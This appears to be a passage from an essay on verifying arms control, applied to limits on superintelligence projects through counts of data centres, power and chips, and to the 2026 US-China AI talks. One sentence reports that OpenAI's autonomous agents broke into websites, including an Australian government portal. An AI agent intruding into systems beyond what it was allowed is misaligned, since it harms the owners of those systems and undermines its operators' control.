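Limits need some way of catching cheats, and how easy that is depends on what governments are trying to limit. In 1972, the first American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers on each side. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large holes in the ground with roads and fences around them. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide the weapons they were counting.

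Satellite monitoring worked for what it covered. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. But the missile agreement limited launchers, which were easiest to count, rather than warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of silos stayed within the limit.

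The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A laboratory growing dangerous bacteria for a weapon can look like one growing them for a vaccine, and neither needs to be large. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

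The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union cheated and ran a secret programme. This is evidence against the view that states in a trust game will keep their word. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which fits a trust game in which the players don't trust each other. Soviet leaders may also have thought that the programme gave them an advantage at little risk to themselves. A government that believed an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its own country would have less reason to cheat, but Chinese and American leaders have not clearly shown that they believe this.

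Better inspections might have helped, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the convention, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe think arms control is so rare mainly because of this tension between openness and security.

### What inspectors could count in AI

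Like biology, AI in general has both civilian and military uses, and the same software serves hospitals, banks and armies. Katzke and Futerman agree that limits on all military AI would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary commercial work, and no economy would yet depend on it. Inspecting such a project would therefore reveal fewer unrelated secrets, especially if governments kept their military computers at other sites.

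They expect the project to need the largest data centres. One of Nvidia's H100 chips uses up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The power lines, transformers and cooling equipment for such a site are hard to hide.

| What inspectors could count | What they could learn | What they could miss |
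|---|---|---|
| **Data centres** | Where the largest sites are and how fast a country is building them | What the computers inside are doing |
| **Electric power** | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Whether the site trains new models or serves customers |
| **Chips** | How much computing a country has, if manufacturers keep honest records | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| **Training runs** | Whether a developer is building a system above the agreed limit | Work split among many smaller sites |
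| **Models and research ideas** | Very little, since a copy fits on a few drives | Stolen models and better methods |

Katzke and Futerman would combine satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. The political problem is that outsiders can observe a building without permission but need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips inside are doing.

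Better software would weaken a limit on chips, just as extra warheads on each missile weaken a limit on missiles. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a developer could reach it with an eighth of the chips after three years. An unchanged limit would then permit far more dangerous systems than intended. Rendall and colleagues expect that such improvements will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that limits would be harder to check if developers learned to train across many sites or needed much less computing.

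Existing data centres are a further difficulty, because a country could comply with a ban on large training runs for years and then use them to break it in a few weeks. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement would be unstable. Governments could lengthen the warning time by limiting how many chips anyone may keep in one place, but that would also limit the commercial services whose revenue pays for the chips.

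Training the largest models is therefore more like deploying missiles, while improving and copying them is more like germ research. An agreement would have the best chance if it covered only the largest projects, started soon and let the two governments lower the limits as software improved. It could delay the danger for some years but would not remove it permanently.

Some useful steps require no counting. Rendall and colleagues recommend that governments share research on AI safety, even without an agreement, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They think joint research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, and suggest including Chinese experts in existing forums on AI safety. The risk is that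 methods for controlling an AI may also make it more useful to an army.

### The talks of 2026

Governments have been giving up even the nuclear checks that once worked. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump wants China to join a new deal, but China's much smaller arsenal gives it less reason to accept limits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

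*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. American officials had, however, announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces statements in which both governments agreed to set up this channel and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

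OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into websites that included an Australian government portal. A channel between the two countries could matter in a similar case, because if one country's agents entered the other's sensitive systems, the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was accidental.

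By mid-November the two governments had still not worked out the details, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The investor Stephen Wu asked who would sit at each end of the line and whether an incident meant, for example, a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, expected them to settle the details in the following days.

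Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the November exchange to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start on the shared safety research Rendall and colleagues recommend. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. This is some evidence that a country negotiates more readily when it is ahead. But Chan also called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

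At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said that China and the United States should always keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit there that AI needed careful watching but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts Trump's remarks with a July speech in which Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

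Bessent described one of these guardrails on television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, also quotes his answer on how this fitted with the race: "We must stay ahead." He saw no conflict, since the rule concerned how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it.

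VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The Czech report also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover more, but nobody has defined what counts as a major military action or said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

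TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a target or simply approved the software's recommendation, and a government could remove the officer's role with a software update. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the pledge has no system for verifying compliance, but neither country has signed the pledge.

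The same day, Trump and Xi held the first three-way summit with Putin. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on a treaty. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. China still insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Gromyko made a similar demand in 1946 for the same reason. The weaker side does not want to submit to controls while the stronger side keeps its advantage. If the United States gained a long lead in AI, China would probably make the same demand about data centres.

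None of the agreements announced in 2026 limits chips or data centres, the parts of an AI programme that inspectors could count most easily. Chips may become harder to count. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s that Washington lets Nvidia sell them, because China was building its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. As that supply grows, American officials will be less able to estimate China's computing power from foreign manufacturers' sales records, and any future agreement will depend more on what Beijing lets inspectors see.
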